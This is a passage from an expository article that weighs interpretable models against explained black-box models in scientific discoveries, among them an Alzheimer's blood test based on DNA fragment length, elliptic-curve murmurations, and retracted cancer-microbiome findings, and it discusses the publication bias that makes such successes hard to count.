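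They tested the regression on 25 people from another study, using the same ranking measure as for the blood-protein models, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Inputs to the simple model | Score on 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

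The model based on fragment length was probably better than guessing, but the data are consistent with anything from barely useful to excellent performance. Its interval overlaps considerably with the one for methylation, so Goodfire's claim that fragment length works better in new groups of patients is only weakly supported. The real test is how the model does on the 25 new people, because resampling doesn't fully solve the problem of choosing among 2,478 inputs with 81 people. A chance difference between the patients and the healthy people in that group will tend to reappear in most of the samples.

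Goodfire acknowledges that the explanation shows what drives the model's predictions, but not whether fragment lengths are predictive because of the disease or because of how the data was collected. For example, if a clinic stores patients' blood for longer than healthy people's before processing it, white blood cells can break open and release long pieces of DNA. Fragment length would then distinguish the two groups without being related to Alzheimer's. The test on a separate group makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it, since both studies might have handled patients' samples differently from healthy people's. The final model, which combines all three kinds of input, did no better than guessing on people with Parkinson's disease (0.51), so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general.

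Both companies would benefit commercially if the finding held up. Goodfire wants to show that its tools lead to discoveries, and Prima Mente is developing diagnostic tests. Goodfire says that validation in larger groups is under way, but no independent test of the fragment-length result seems to have appeared yet. The biotechnology magazine GEN nevertheless reports that Pleiades has "demonstrated" the value of fragment patterns as a marker, and describes a clinical study of Pleiades at 15 sites in the UK. Because Pleiades also uses methylation, good results in that study would support the model as a whole but would not by themselves show that fragment length reflects the disease.

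A readable model could have found this pattern if someone had thought to include fragment lengths among its inputs. The idea already existed in cancer research, but nobody had applied it systematically to Alzheimer's.

### Discoveries from readable models

The clearest discovery from simple methods is also in mathematics. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, such as $y^2 + y = x^3 - x$. Each curve has a rank, a whole number that is zero if the equation has finitely many solutions in fractions and positive if it has infinitely many. No known method calculates the rank of every curve.

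Mathematicians can get clues about the rank by choosing a prime number $p$ and counting the solutions when only remainders after division by $p$ matter. They compare the count, including one extra solution "at infinity", with $p + 1$:

$$a_p = p + 1 - \text{number of solutions}$$

For the curve above and $p = 11$, there are 16 ordinary solutions and the extra one, so $a_{11} = 12 - 17 = -5$. Curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions, which makes $a_p$ lower.

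*Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reported a pattern in these numbers that nobody had noticed. According to the team's later account, *Murmurations* (2026), they had fitted a logistic regression to predict the rank from the values of $a_p$. *Mathematical Data Science* (2025) describes a dataset for this purpose with 16,000 curves each of rank 0 and rank 1. *Murmurations* reports that the regression could distinguish the two ranks with about 96% precision. Since such a simple model worked, the typical values of $a_p$ had to differ between the groups, so the obvious next step was to calculate the averages.

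For curves in one range of complexity, the averages at three primes were:

| Prime | Average $a_p$, even rank | Average $a_p$, odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

At the primes 13 and 97, curves of odd rank have more solutions on average than curves of even rank, as mathematicians would expect, but at 53 they have fewer. Across many primes, the two averages swing back and forth like a flock of starlings, hence the name "murmurations". Once the graph is rescaled, the swings have the same shape for more complex curves, even though the groups have no curves in common.

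Principal component analysis, another simple method, finds the weighted sum along which the data vary most. The team ran it without the ranks, but the weights still rose and fell in the same way as the averages. Other mathematicians have since proved theorems about murmurations, so the pattern is not just an accident of the dataset.

Researchers have also applied explained neural networks to elliptic curves, which allows an unusually direct comparison. According to He and colleagues, saliency curves and the networks' internal filters do detect murmurations, but known quantities called Mestre–Nagao sums dominate the signal. These sums predict rank well, so a network trained to predict rank is likely to rely on them, and someone who explained the network faithfully would mostly have rediscovered them.

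Machine learning wasn't strictly necessary either. Experts at a 2023 workshop remarked that mathematicians could have spotted murmurations in data from the 1950s. They would only have needed to average the values at each prime over many curves, instead of adding up the values for one curve, but nobody had a reason to try.

In *Death by Round Numbers*, an early version of the research on doctors' treatment thresholds, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2022) fitted additive models to hospital data and looked for odd shapes in the curves for risk of death. Some curves had sudden steps at round numbers. In others, sicker patients had a lower risk than healthier ones. For example, patients with moderately high creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, died more often than patients with very high levels, probably because doctors treat the worst cases more aggressively.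 The team estimated that this pattern reflects about 8,000 excess deaths a year in the United States.

Similar patterns appeared in several datasets, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the number of deaths that earlier treatment would prevent is a causal estimate, and no randomised trial has tested it. Lengerich and colleagues say that all accurate models learn these effects but only interpretable ones reveal them. That claim seems a little too strong, because a partial dependence plot of a black box could show the same steps, just as it could have shown the asthma effect.

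Symbolic regression led Saveliev and colleagues to hypothesize that methylation within genes reduces pauses in the copying of genes into RNA, because their equation gave it a negative weight. Biologists had disagreed about what methylation does there. When the team treated human cancer cells with 5-azacytidine, a drug that removes methylation, pauses became more frequent and stronger in both repetitions of the experiment, as the equation had predicted.

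The drug also gets into RNA and can disturb cells in other ways, so some of the effect may not be due to methylation. Still, the experiment could easily have contradicted the hypothesis. To check how much the hypothesis depended on chance, the team also ran the search ten times, and the hypothesis appeared in seven runs. They describe the equation as an approximation that suggests what to test, not as the mechanism.

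Black boxes predicted pausing better than the equation in the team's main comparison, which used an earlier dataset without the methylation measurements. The average squared error was 0.0111 for the equation and 0.0072 for the best network, so the equation missed some of what was predictable. An attribution method applied to a black box might also have shown that methylation mattered, but nobody seems to have tried this on the same data.

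### Claims that failed

Both approaches have also produced claims that turned out to be wrong. In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported that traces of microbes in blood and tumours could distinguish many types of cancer. Their boosted trees were extremely accurate. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reanalysed the data and found that much of the supposed microbial DNA was human. Worse, the step meant to remove differences between laboratories had given each type of cancer its own artificial pattern, even for microbes that had not been detected. *Nature* retracted the original paper in 2024.

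The explanation of the model listed a genus of shrimp viruses among the important microbes, which was a warning sign because these viruses have no obvious connection with human tumours. An interpretable model would probably have been just as accurate on the altered data and equally wrong about cancer. Either kind of model could have helped an expert notice the problem, but finding its cause required going back to the original measurements.

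Google Flu Trends is a well-known failure of a simple model. It estimated how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness, using a formula with one input, the share of Google searches that matched a set of terms. A computer had originally selected 45 terms from 50 million candidates. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues report that its estimates in early 2013 were more than double the official figures. The formula's simplicity had not kept its input connected to flu. The researchers blame the selection of terms that had matched past flu seasons by coincidence, along with changes to Google's search engine.

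### Why the successes are hard to count

The table compares the eight main cases. The last column is partly guesswork, because researchers have used both approaches on the same kind of data only for elliptic curves.

| Finding | What the model or explanation contributed | Independent check | Could the other approach have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knot signature and slope | Picked three inputs out of about 12 | Proof | Probably |
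| Polynomials from graphs | Pointed to an unexpected type of line | Proof for one split of each graph | Unlikely |
| Class of antibiotics | Suggested shared structures to test | Laboratory and mice | Unclear |
| Faces and judges' decisions | Helped people name two new features | Experiment with laypeople | Not without the new features |
| DNA fragments in Alzheimer's | Suggested what to measure | 25 people from another study | Yes, with fragment length as an input |
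| Murmurations | Suggested comparing averages | Theorems | Possibly, but known sums dominate |
| Treatment thresholds | Showed steps and reversals in risk | Several datasets, no trial | Probably |
| Methylation and pausing | Suggested the direction of an effect | Laboratory experiment | Probably |

The approaches are less separate in practice than in the arguments for them. The idea came from a black box in six of the eight cases, if the language model that suggested terms for the pausing equation counts. The researchers did not rest their claim on the black box alone in any of the six. They turned the idea into something simpler, such as a formula, a named feature or a short list of measurements, and then tried to prove or test it. The other two cases involved no black box.

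Explained black boxes were most useful when the raw data were graphs, molecules, photographs or DNA, and nobody yet knew which quantities to measure. The knot theorem is the exception, because its inputs were already defined, and its black box also looks the easiest to replace with a readable model. Where someone had already defined meaningful inputs, as with hospital measurements and elliptic curves, readable models led to discoveries directly.

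But teams rarely publish explanations that led nowhere, so these cases are a biased sample, and nobody knows how many attempts failed for each one that succeeded. Suppose 200 teams explain black boxes, 100 teams fit readable models, and 5% of each group discover something. The first group will make 10 discoveries and the second 5, although the two approaches worked equally often.

Publicity also distorts the count. Davis notes that the knot and graph theorems became famous because of the AI, which gave everyone involved a reason to emphasise its role. He also wants to know how many ways of presenting the graphs the team tried before one worked. Discoveries from readable models are undercounted, because scientists have been fitting regressions for more than a century and hardly anyone calls a discovery made with one a success for interpretable machine learning.

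Some researchers test whether a method can recover things people already know, so that they can also see what it misses. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) split an image network's activity into 16,384 features without telling the program what to look for, then checked the features against labelled photographs. On everyday scenes, a basic sparse autoencoder had a reasonably good feature for 26% of the labelled categories, compared with 8% for principal component analysis. The team also recovered fish parts and the wing markings that experts use to tell apart butterflies that mimic one another. They present these tests as preparation for discovery and leave the search for unknown phenomena to future work. Unknown features will also be harder to recognise, because there are no labels to check them against.
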